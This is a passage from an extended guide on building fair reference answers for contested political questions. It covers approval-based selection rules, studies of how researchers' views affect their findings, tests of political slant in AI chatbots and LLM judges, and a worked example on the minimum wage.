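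Experimental History's blog post *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an American version of the test. 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 political statements, some genuine and some by people pretending to belong to the other party, and earned up to $4 for spotting the fakes. The result suggests that an ordinary person can describe a position they reject well enough for its holders to accept the description, which is encouraging for a builder.

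If readers rate how much they agree with a reason, as in the study by Brand and colleagues, a vague reason may score higher than a specific one. More opponents of the closures would probably agree that "access matters" than that "the council should reopen Mill Street to taxis". Asking readers to pick out the impostor avoids this problem, because a vague paragraph may stand out among specific ones.

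Software can find some faults in a draft before the builder recruits anyone. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested automatic scores for summaries of one side's case. These scores resemble coverage and validity, but they count a side's main points instead of whole positions. The scores the paper recommends picked the better of two summaries about three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. A builder can use them to flag a draft for another look, but not to approve it.

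Passing an ideological Turing test shows that a paragraph describes one position faithfully, but not that the position's claims are true or that the whole answer treats the sides fairly. To check that the whole answer is fair, the builder has to show it to people on both sides.

### Community Notes

The social network X already requires approval from both sides in its Community Notes system. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. In general, X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other have both found it helpful. X uses past ratings to identify who usually disagrees, so it doesn't need to ask volunteers about their politics.

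In simplified form, it treats each rating as

Rating = note's general helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The part in brackets accounts for people's tendency to like notes from their own side. X decides whether to show a note based on the general helpfulness that remains.

Suppose 90 raters lean one way (+1) and 10 lean the other way (−1), and they rate two notes from 0 to 1.

| | Average among the 90 | Average among the 10 | Average among all 100 | General helpfulness |
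|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Note that both groups like | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The partisan note has the higher simple average because its supporters outnumber its critics. But its ratings fit a general helpfulness of 0.5 and a leaning of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The other note has no leaning, so its general helpfulness is 0.7 and it ranks first.

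For a builder, the main drawback of this system is that readers see nothing when no note about a divisive post satisfies both groups. The builder has to provide a reference answer regardless, so they need a way to choose the best available draft, even if neither side likes it much.

### How maximum equal approval works

Maximum equal approval is one such rule. Stray and colleagues start with an approval score for each side. Readers say how strongly they agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and their answers are scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). A side's approval score is the average among the people who hold that position.

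Suppose residents for and against expansion rate four drafts about the streets.

| Draft | Score from residents for expansion | Score from residents against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The case for expansion | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| B. The case against | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| C. One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| D. A few vague remarks | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Draft D has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer draft C. The first step is therefore to discard any draft if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. The remaining drafts, A, B and C, form the Pareto frontier. The second step is to choose the one with the smallest gap, which is C.

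If the builder could write endless small variations, the frontier would be a continuous line sloping down from drafts that one side prefers to drafts that the other prefers, and the two sides would approve equally at exactly one point on it. But the builder has only a few drafts, so the way of measuring the gap can matter. Suppose one draft scores 0.50 and 0.55 with the two sides, and another scores 0.70 and 0.52. Both are on the frontier, and the first has the smaller gap, but the second is much more popular with one side and only slightly less popular with the other. A builder who chose the draft with the highest minimum score would pick the second, which seems better.

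### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 American political issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, worded anywhere from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. They collected eight responses to each question, or 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were default answers from different language models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced.

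The instructions for the balanced answer also work as a template for a short reference answer on a value question. The model first wrote the case for each side separately. It then shortened the two cases to paragraphs of equal length and added a brief opening and a closing comment on the trade-offs, keeping the whole answer within 150 words. The case in favour came first for half the questions.

The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each gave their own position on four of the issues and read one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each response on seven statements and explained what they liked or disliked. The researchers published the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. The table gives the average scores over all 20 issues, and how often each type of response was on the frontier and had the best equal approval.

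| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Best equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% of issues | 60% of issues |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
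| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

The balanced responses did best by a wide margin, and the researchers' three ways of measuring the gap all gave the same 60%. Grok's scores show why an even result isn't enough. Its average gap was as small as the balanced responses', but both sides liked its answers less. The average also hides some large differences, because liberals liked Grok's answers more on some issues and conservatives liked them more on others.

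The scores are averages of ratings, in which a reader who neither agreed nor disagreed counts as 0.5 and one who agreed counts as 0.75. A score of 0.68 for a balanced response therefore means that the typical reaction was mild approval, not that 68% of people approved. Still, each side scored it only about six points below a response written entirely from that side's position. When readers rated whether the response was fair, the drop was two points or less. People can apparently recognise an answer as fair while wishing it agreed with them more.

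Results for single issues are less certain. Only about 19 people read each response, roughly nine from each side. The researchers combined the ten questions on each issue, which gives about 93 readers per side for each type of response. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's score on an issue has a margin of error of about 0.06. When two types of response had close scores, their order could be due to chance.

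A builder comparing drafts faces the same problem. With that standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 between two drafts requires about 140 readers per side for each draft. A difference of 0.05 requires about 560. Few builders can recruit that many readers for every question, so it makes sense to test only drafts that differ in important ways.

### Where balance cost the most approval

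On some issues, balance lowered scores much more. People who wanted abortion to be illegal in all or most cases scored the balanced responses 26 points lower than responses written from their own position. On moving some police funding to social services, the liberal side's score dropped by 14 points. Stray and colleagues think these readers disapproved of including the other side at all. They say bias in the balanced responses wasn't the cause, since each side had a paragraph of its own.

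That explanation is plausible, and some comments support it. One reader wrote about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". But equal length doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Every balanced response ended with the trade-offs in the debate, and someone who believes that abortion is killing may not accept that there is a trade-off. For that reader, the closing paragraph favours the other side. A builder could test this by showing some readers a version without that paragraph.

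Some readers accused the balanced responses of false both-sidesism, or false balance. This complaint appeared in 10% of the comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced response, compared with 6% for default responses. However, only 4% of readers, about 150 people, strongly disliked the balanced responses, and about 15 of them made the complaint. It was therefore rare, though it may well be justified when the evidence clearly favours one side.

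A more common complaint, at 45%, among people who strongly disliked balanced responses was that the responses were one-sided. Psychologists have often found that people with strong opinions see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, a pattern called the hostile media effect. An accusation of bias is therefore a reason to look at the draft again, but weak evidence that the draft is biased. If people on both sides make the accusation about equally often, that may just show how strongly they feel.

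### What counts as a side

The study had exactly two sides on every issue, so comparing them was easier than it would be on the streets question, which has three positions. A builder could extend the rule to three groups by choosing the draft whose lowest group score is highest. But someone still has to decide which groups count. If the few residents who want to ban cars from the whole city centre were counted as a fourth group, their low scores could rule out drafts that everyone else liked.

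Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides with a size threshold like the one Fish and colleagues use. Each chosen side then counts equally, whatever its size, which gives people in a small group more influence than they would have in a simple vote. Stray and colleagues see this as some protection for minorities, who often have less power. They accept that equal treatment can preserve an unfair situation, and that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be right.

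### Approval is not accuracy

Readers can approve of an answer that is wrong. Suppose a draft says that exempting disabled drivers would restore most of the trips disabled residents have lost. Supporters of expansion may like this because it removes an objection, and opponents may like it because it recognises a problem they have complained about. But two of the five experts doubt the claim, so the draft could beat the others on how equally the two sides approve of it while overstating what the experts agree on.

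The rule can also favour drafts that leave out facts one side dislikes. If careful measurements show that deliveries took longer, mentioning this may lower the draft's score among supporters of expansion and widen the gap. A builder who looked only at approval might then choose a draft that omits it.

Stray and colleagues studied value questions, so their results don't show what would happen in a factual dispute. They expect that the rule would encourage accuracy there too, because each side would object to misleading arguments from the other. They cite a 2025 study by Martel and others which found that political motives help crowdsourced fact-checking, but they describe their claim as a hypothesis for future work. It seems most likely to hold when one side knows about an error and has a reason to complain. The rule offers little protection against an error that both sides believe or that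 neither can notice.

Asking readers whether the answer is accurate may not help much. In the PARETO data, ratings of approval, fairness, bias and trust rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues note that earlier research on news found the same for accuracy and honesty. A reader who dislikes an answer tends to rate it poorly on everything, so low accuracy ratings may not mean that anyone has found a mistake.

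Stray rejects another possible test of neutrality, whether the answer leaves readers' opinions unchanged, because good arguments and new facts ought to change some people's minds. A system trained never to influence anyone would have to hide the most useful information. If residents become less keen on expansion after learning about the delivery delays, that doesn't show the answer was slanted.

The safest approach is for the builder to first reject any draft that contradicts the record or leaves out a required fact or position, and then use approval to choose among the rest. This may mean accepting a lower approval score or a wider gap in approval between the sides.

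### Revising the draft after the test

Readers' comments are often more useful than their scores because they suggest what to change. The builder can respond differently to each kind of comment.

| Comment from a reader | What the builder does |
|---|---|
| "Deliveries were only slower in the first month." | Checks the records and corrects the answer if the reader is right |
| "You left out people who travel by taxi." | Adds the argument if it is missing from the record, then decides whether the answer needs it |
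| "Nobody on our side calls it a car ban." | Changes the wording |
| "You shouldn't mention the other side at all." | Keeps the other side, and records the objection |

The revised draft should be tested with new readers. People who see their own suggestion in the text may approve of it for that reason, and those who have read several versions no longer react like someone seeing the answer for the first time. The builder should also keep the rejected drafts and their scores, so that a later builder who prefers different wording can check whether readers have already scored it.

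## Measuring how much the answer depends on who built it

Someone else building a reference answer to the same question would choose some of the sources, positions, experts and wording differently. The most direct way to measure how much this changes the answer is to have several people build one independently and compare the results.

### One dataset, 73 teams

Social scientists have run this experiment with data analysis. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The surveys asked people in many countries whether the government should provide things such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then analysed the data in its own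 way.

No two teams made the same major decisions or arrived at the same set of numbers. Estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive but clustered around zero, the effect reported in the earlier study. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

One likely reason is that decisions matter in combination. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, cite a later simulation in which no single decision made much difference but combinations explained a lot. In the streets example, suppose drivers crowd the neighbouring streets only in the first month of a closure. A builder who counts injuries on those streets and uses only the first month's figures will find no benefit, while any other combination of the two choices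 will show a fall in injuries. Examining each choice separately would not reveal why that builder's answer differs.

The teams also had less freedom than someone building a reference answer, who chooses the sources, positions and wording. The teams couldn't choose their data or question. Builders might therefore differ more than the teams did, though the experiment doesn't measure that.

### Do researchers' views predict their results?

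Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 paper concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation in their results. Breznau, one of the organisers, and Borjas later reanalysed 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams and concluded that the researchers' views on immigration did matter.

On average, the 31 pro-immigration teams estimated that immigration slightly increased support for social programmes (0.014), and the nine anti-immigration teams estimated that it slightly reduced support (−0.019). The groups differed more in how often they found a statistically significant negative effect, which was in 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates and 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and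 size, the gap between the two averages grew from 0.033 to 0.085, which is the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates.

They traced about two thirds of this gap to five decisions, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals per year. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive.

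The two papers disagree partly because the first one compared teams after adjusting for the methods they chose. Suppose opponents of the street closures tend to count injuries on neighbouring streets, while supporters tend not to. Opponents and supporters who make the same choice will get the same result, so adjusting for the choice hides the effect of their views, which influence the result through that choice.

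Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the new finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. The adjustment for discipline compares teams with similar academic backgrounds, but the coding put four teams in categories of their own, with no other teams to compare them to. Those teams' 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis, therefore had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they calculated and weighted the estimates as the 2022 paper had.

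In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They ran 883 alternative analyses and found an effect in 88% of them, at a lenient threshold for significance. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which sides with the critics, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found an effect in only three, all close to Borjas and Breznau's preferred version. So two groups that analysed the same data and checked their work carefully still disagree about whether researchers' views affect their results.

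The critics seem to have the better case for now. The raw difference in averages was small and became large only after the adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau themselves call their evidence exploratory. Their data included only nine anti-immigration teams, and some researchers may have hidden such views from the organisers.

No one in this dispute denies that the estimates varied widely. Even in Borjas and Breznau's main analysis, the teams' views, disciplines, skills, experience and size together explained only about 7% of the variation. Recruiting one builder from each side of a question would therefore miss most of the differences between builders. Recruiting at least two from each side is better, because the difference between the answers of two people who agree on the policy shows how much of the variation is unrelated to their views.

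### The same statement under a different name

Builders also have to judge other people's claims, and the name attached to a claim can affect their judgement. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists. For each statement, they randomly showed a participant a mainstream economist's name, the name of someone outside or further from the mainstream, or no name. Participants didn't know that the names varied.

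Javdani and Chang found that economists agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream person or to no one. Yet 82% of the economists said that people should judge a statement only by its content. The two researchers conclude that economists show both ideological bias and deference to authority. The effects differed by factors such as country, research area and gender.

An economist could reply that it is reasonable to consider the source, as Goldman's novices do, especially when time is short. A name can also change what a statement seems to mean, since "markets need rules" suggests different policies when a Marxist says it than when a central banker does. These are good reasons not to treat every effect of a name as prejudice, but they are a weaker defence for the participants who had said that only content should count, and weaker still for a builder, who has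 time to read the argument.

Conclusions can influence judgements of quality in the same way. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments in which researchers reviewed a study whose conclusion the organisers had varied. In the first, left-leaning psychologists rated a manuscript higher if it found that student activists had greater well-being than other students. In the second, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design higher when its result had left-liberal implications.

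A builder can guard against both problems with little effort. An assistant removes the authors' names and the results from each study, then reveals them after the builder has graded its methods. If the builder later changes a grade, the record should contain both grades and the reason for the change.

### Two tests of chatbots that disagree

People who test AI systems for political bias also have to choose a standard to measure against, and their results depend on it. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six AI models about American policy, including the death penalty, healthcare and taxes on the wealthy. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. But when Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models on Swedish politics for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing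 Assistance* (2026), GPT wrote neutral text more often than the others.

| | Washington Post | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a policy question | Write an essay, speech, social media post or other text about a proposal |
| Length | Up to 30 words | Up to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) |
| Country | United States | Sweden |
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, a version from May 2026 |
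| Yardstick | Left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both | For the proposal, against it or neutral |
| Result for GPT | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | At least half the texts neutral on 77 of 107 issues |

The length limit probably explains part of the difference. A model with 30 words may give only the argument it ranks highest. But the limit doesn't force a model to take a side. In Hwang's report in the Dong-A Ilbo, one question was whether to keep or phase out racial preferences in college hiring. ChatGPT's answer supported keeping them, with clear goals and regular reviews, while Gemini and Claude each gave one argument for and one against within the same limit.

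The yardsticks also measure different things. In the Swedish study, an essay supporting lower taxes and an essay supporting a wealth tax both count as "for the proposal", although one leans right and the other left. A model that argued for whatever proposal it received would therefore look very one-sided without having any political leaning. The prompts may encourage this, because an example of the supposedly neutral version asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. With that version, no model argued mostly against any of the 107 proposals.

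Both results are also less precise than they look. The Post's percentages are consistent with a test of about 30 questions. Even if those were a random sample of policy questions, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Business Today reports that 43% of Claude's answers and 40% of Grok's contained only left-leaning arguments, which is a difference of one answer if there were 30 questions. But Grok gave only one side much more often than Claude did (73% of answers versus 43%), because another 33% of Grok's answers contained only right-leaning arguments and none of Claude's did.

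Bruinsma and colleagues collected far more text, 148,302 responses, because they combined the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing each prompt. But another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the responses, and the researchers had not finished checking its classifications against those of human coders. Their "neutral" label also covers texts that are descriptive or unclear, so a bland summary with no arguments would count as neutral without being balanced.

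The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. The press release, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as a sign that most models are near the political centre. That is hard to tell from the scale they used, which ran from −2 (completely against a proposal) to +2 (completely for it), because no party could have a 0. A model that scored a neutral 0 on everything would be 1 point from a party with only mild positions and 2 points from a party with only strong ones, regardless of which proposals those parties supported.

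The country and the task can also affect the answer. Bruinsma and colleagues report that in a similar test in the United States, all models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a study in Denmark in which the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. A model might well write a balanced essay on every issue and still name a party when asked for a recommendation.

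A third way to measure slant is to ask readers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They found Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Post's test ranked the two companies the same way a year later, with newer models. The match between the two rankings gives the Post's result some support, at least for short answers to American questions. But The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and readers too may see a slant in an accurate statement.

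These tests differed in task, answer length, country, model and method of measurement, so they don't show how much each factor matters. A builder could find out by changing one factor at a time. For example, the same version of GPT could answer the Post's questions in 30 words and again in 300, with the same people sorting both sets of answers.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Wikipedia and Grokipedia provide another comparison between builders because they cover the same subjects. Volunteers write Wikipedia, while AI generates the articles in Grokipedia, which Elon Musk released in October 2025 as an alternative. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's but derived much of their content from it. The two encyclopedias differed more on elected officials and controversial topics than on other subjects.

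Grokipedia also cited many more sources than Wikipedia did that English Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or have blacklisted. These included dozens of citations to sites such as Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and Infowars, which is known for conspiracy theories. Using Wikipedia's own ratings favors Wikipedia, because its editors would avoid sources they had already rejected. Triedman and Mantzarlis partly address this by also using ratings from outside scholars, which gave a similar result.

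*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The networks of who did what to whom were largely the same. The articles differed mainly in wording, with Grokipedia using more language about conflict and more moral judgement. Two builders can therefore agree on almost all the facts and still leave readers with different impressions.

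Results about political leaning are harder to interpret. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used language models to examine 1,394 pairs of articles, and they describe two earlier comparisons with 6 and 395 pairs. The comparison with 395 pairs used a small model, gemma3:4b, to classify the framing of the introductions alone, so it could not have detected an argument missing from the rest of an article.

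For someone building a reference answer, copying between encyclopedias matters more than their leanings. A builder who finds the same claim in Wikipedia and Grokipedia might count it as confirmed twice, but if Grokipedia took the claim from Wikipedia, the two count as one source.

### Models as builders and judges

Language models can also build references themselves. *Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 300 difficult research questions in which models did much of the drafting of the references. AI agents divided each question into tasks, searched the web and extracted facts and conclusions. Experts then corrected the resulting network of claims, added their own conclusions and edited a final report. Each reply gets one score for how much of the network it covers and another for objectivity, which depends on whether it expresses the same degree of uncertainty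 as the reference.

Having experts edit a draft saves a great deal of work, but they can more easily spot a wrong claim than a missing position. It would be safer for them to list the positions before they see the draft. Any mistakes in the reference also carry over into the objectivity score.

A model may favour one side more when it judges answers than when it writes them. It can describe both sides when asked whether the city should expand its car-free streets, but it has to choose when asked which of two replies is better, so a preference that never appears in its answers can affect its verdicts. A builder can check for this by giving the judging model pairs of equally good one-sided replies, one for expansion and one against, and showing each pair in both orders. If the model picks the reply for expansion much more than half the time, it is probably favouring that side.

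Models used as judges also make errors in one direction. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Mislabelling neutral articles matters more for a builder, because a judge that does this would mark down balanced replies for a slant they don't have.

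A judging model can also mark a reply against what it learned in training instead of the reference. Suppose that deliveries took longer according to the reference, but the model learned from older articles that closures speed deliveries up. It might then mark a correct reply as wrong, perhaps only on some runs. To test for this, the builder can reverse a few facts in a copy of the reference and have the model score the same replies again. The marks for those facts should reverse too. If they don't, the model is not following the reference, and a person should score those items.

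Taking a majority vote among several judging models doesn't fix a bias they share. Agreement between models is useful only after each has passed tests like these.

### A check with several builders

The experiment on immigration and welfare suggests a procedure for measuring how much a reference answer depends on its builder.

1. An organiser recruits at least two builders from each side of the question and asks for their views before they see any sources.
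2. The builders receive the same question and the same instructions, and each makes a complete reference without contact with the others.
3. Each builder keeps a record of choices, including options they tried and rejected.
4. People with different views review the choices, first without and then with the finished reference.
5. A checker scores every reply against every reference and reports all the scores.

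Questions about the builders' views should be specific. A commenter on the blog post about Borjas and Breznau's study pointed out that "immigration increases support for welfare" isn't clearly the pro-immigration answer, because some libertarians favour immigration in the hope that it will reduce that support. For the street closures, the organiser should therefore ask whether the city should expand them and what the builder expects to find about injuries, deliveries and disabled access. Someone outside the project can hold the answers until the references are finished, which makes it easier for people to admit unpopular views.

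The organiser also has to decide how much to fix in the instructions. If the instructions name the sources, the positions and the experts, the references will look alike because the organiser made the important choices. If they fix nothing, one builder may write about traffic and another about disability law. A reasonable compromise is to fix the question, the date and the meaning of balance for each part, and leave everything else open.

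Borjas and Breznau could not tell which analyses the teams had tried and dropped, because the experiment didn't record them. They suggest that a researcher may stop looking after finding a result that supports an appealing story. A builder can likewise stop searching once the evidence for a favoured position looks strong. The builder should therefore write down the stopping rule in advance and note when the search ended.

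For the first stage of review, the organiser can copy the original experiment, in which four or five researchers from other teams reviewed each research design without knowing whose it was or what result it gave. The moderate teams received the best average score (0.35 on a standardised scale), ahead of the anti-immigration teams (0.03) and the pro-immigration teams (−0.33). Borjas and Breznau warn that this doesn't prove the moderates right. The reviewers may have preferred familiar methods, and an unusual method can be closer to the truth. The organiser should therefore ask the builder of a low-scoring reference to answer the objections in writing, rather than discard the reference for its score alone.

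In the second stage, a reviewer from the other side checks the finished reference for omissions and unfair wording. The builder can accept a correction or reject it with a reason. Factual errors, such as a wrong delivery time, need correcting in every reference that contains them, because a disagreement about something both builders could look up isn't a difference of opinion. The checker should keep each reference as it was before and after this stage, because the corrections will usually make the references more alike.

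### When the references rank two models differently

Suppose three builders, A, B and C, have each made a reference for the streets question, and a checker measures how much of each one two models cover. (One builder from each side and one undecided is fewer than the procedure calls for, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

| | A, for expansion | B, undecided | C, against expansion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
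| Model P | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model Q | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| P minus Q | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |

The checker would report that P is clearly better if it used only A's reference, and that Q is better by the same amount if it used only C's. The models' averages are equal, but reporting only the averages would suggest that the models are interchangeable, which is also wrong.

The next step is to find out where the references differ. Say that each contains 20 arguments, of which ten appear in all three.

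| Arguments | Covered by P | Covered by Q |
|---|---|---|
| The ten that all three builders listed | 7 | 7 |
| A's other ten | 7 | 4 |
| B's other ten | 5 | 5 |
| C's other ten | 3 | 6 |

The models do equally well on everything the builders agree on. If A's other arguments are mostly about safety and air quality, and C's are mostly about deliveries and access, the checker can report that P gives a fuller case for expansion and Q a fuller case against it, which is much more useful than either ranking or the tie.

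The builders should look at each argument that appears in only one reference and decide whether it is a duplicate, a mistake, something the others missed or a real difference of judgement. Only real differences of judgement should remain as differences between the references. Keeping only the ten shared arguments to remove the disagreement would be a mistake, because A and B may have missed an argument that only C listed, such as the problem of reaching a clinic by taxi.

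The average also depends on which builders take part. If a fourth builder produced the same scores as A, P's average would rise to 0.63 and Q's would fall to 0.59, so P would seem better. A checker could instead compare each model's lowest score, which is 0.50 for P and 0.55 for Q. This comparison favours Q, and adding more builders like A wouldn't change that, but a single eccentric builder could decide the result.

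Three builders are enough to reveal a large reversal but not to measure a small gap. The differences between P and Q in the example have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the builders were a random sample, the margin of error for the average difference would be

4.30 × 0.15 / √3 ≈ 0.37

where 4.30 is the usual multiplier for a sample of three. An average lead of less than 0.37 could therefore be due to the choice of builders. Detecting a true lead of 0.10 four times out of five would take about 20 builders, and a lead of 0.05 would take about 70. Few projects could afford that, so a claim that one model covers a contested question slightly better than another usually needs many questions as well as several builders.

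In a benchmark with hundreds of questions, one builder could write the reference answers for most of them, and three or more could each write answers for the same random tenth. If models rank the same in that tenth whichever builder's answers are used, the ranking on the other questions probably doesn't depend much on the builder either. If the ranking changes, the published scores should include a warning about the size of the change, and people who use the benchmark should ignore any gap between models smaller than that.

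## The minimum wage worked through from question to reference answer

Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment, and should it be raised? Economists have argued about this for more than thirty years. In *The 30-Year Debate Over the Minimum Wage Is Still Not Settled*, Jayakumar (2026) collects recent headlines from the Wall Street Journal and The Economist that show the argument remains open. The question suits a worked example because it combines disputed facts with a value judgement, and campaigners on both sides publish lists of findings that favour them.

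Nobody can answer the question without knowing how large the rise would be. The builder here uses a rise in the American federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour, where it has been since 2009, to $17, as in a Senate bill, the Raise the Wage Act of 2023. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress nonpartisan estimates, analysed that bill. Many states already have higher minimums, so a federal rise would change less there.

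### The parts of the question and the reference population

| Part | Kind | Reference population |
|---|---|---|
| How many jobs would the rise cost? | Factual | Economists who have published studies of minimum wages |
| What would happen to low-wage workers' incomes? | Factual | The same economists |
| Who would bear the cost? | Factual | The same economists |
| Is higher pay for many worth lost jobs for some? | Value | American voters |

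For the factual parts, the builder should choose economists who have studied minimum wages, since most economists have not. These specialists know the data and one another's mistakes, but they also have reputations to protect, and a few of them produce much of the evidence. David Neumark of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote several of the papers below that find job losses, and Arindrajit Dube of the University of Massachusetts Amherst co-wrote several that find few or none. The builder should treat papers by the same team as only partly independent.

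Economists have no special authority over the value part of the question. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which polls a panel of leading economists, once asked them separately whether a $9 minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment and whether its benefits were large enough to make it a desirable policy. An economist can consistently answer yes to both.

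In a March poll of 1,000 registered voters, 44% chose raising the minimum wage as more important and 43% chose increasing the number of entry-level jobs (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Low-wage workers have the most to gain or lose, so a builder who can commission a poll should also count their answers separately.

### Five positions on what to do

- Raise the minimum to $20 or more. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) proposes two thirds of the median hourly wage, which would mean $20 by 2030 or $25 by 2038, to bring workers within reach of a living wage.
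- Raise it to about $15 to $17. The open letter Economic Policy Institute's *Economists in support of a federal minimum wage of $15 by 2025* puts the gain from $15 at $107 billion in higher wages for 32 million workers.
- Set it according to local conditions. Christian Leuz, an economist who answered a 2021 poll by the Kent Clark Center, wrote that this would be better than one uniform wage.
- Keep the federal minimum where it is and help low earners through tax credits. In the video Hoover Institution's *Is Minimum Wage A Dead End?*, Neumark argues that the credits reach poor families more reliably and don't limit employment.
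- Leave pay to the market. The campaign group behind Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Unintended Consequences of Minimum Wage Hikes* thinks it a misconception that governments can set wages accurately.

The builder treats $15 and $17 as one position because most of the difference is inflation. Consumer prices rose by about a sixth between early 2021, when the campaign was for $15, and late 2023, when it took about $17.50 to buy what $15 had bought before.

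### Two reviews of the same research

Economists disagree even about what past studies found. In *Myth or measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2022) quote one summary that "it is now well established that higher minimum wages do not reduce employment" and another describing the evidence as very mixed. They collected the American studies published since 1992 and, where they could, asked the researchers which estimate was their main one. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 79.3% of the papers had a negative estimate. Neumark and Shirley found stronger evidence of job losses for teenagers, young adults and less-educated workers, and less one-sided evidence for low-wage industries.

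Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, measured how large the losses were. Their measure is

Own-wage elasticity = % change in a group's employment / % change in its average wage

The median across 72 published studies was −0.13. If a minimum wage raises a group's average pay by 10%, employment in the group falls by 1.3%, and the group's total pay changes by a factor of

1.10 × 0.987 ≈ 1.086

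The group as a whole therefore gains 8.6% instead of 10%. Dube and Zipperer estimate that job losses cancel around 13% of the potential gain. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* classifies an elasticity between 0 and −0.4 as a small loss and anything beyond −0.8 as a large one.

The two reviews agree more than their reputation suggests, since a median of −0.13 means that more than half the estimates are negative. Neumark and Shirley counted how many results were negative or positive, while Dube and Zipperer measured the size of the effect. Their samples also differ. Dube and Zipperer's collection, which has 97 studies in its 2025 version, includes Britain, the European Union and Canada, and accepts only studies in which the minimum wage measurably raised pay. That rule is reasonable, since the effect of higher pay on jobs can't be studied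 where pay didn't rise. A builder can fairly conclude from both reviews that most studies found some job loss, and that it was typically small.

According to a popular claim, 85% of the most credible studies find job losses. CEPR (2013), a left-leaning think tank, traced the claim to a 2007 review by Neumark and William Wascher. The figure depends on who decides which studies are credible, so the builder leaves it out of the answer.

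### Publication bias and research design

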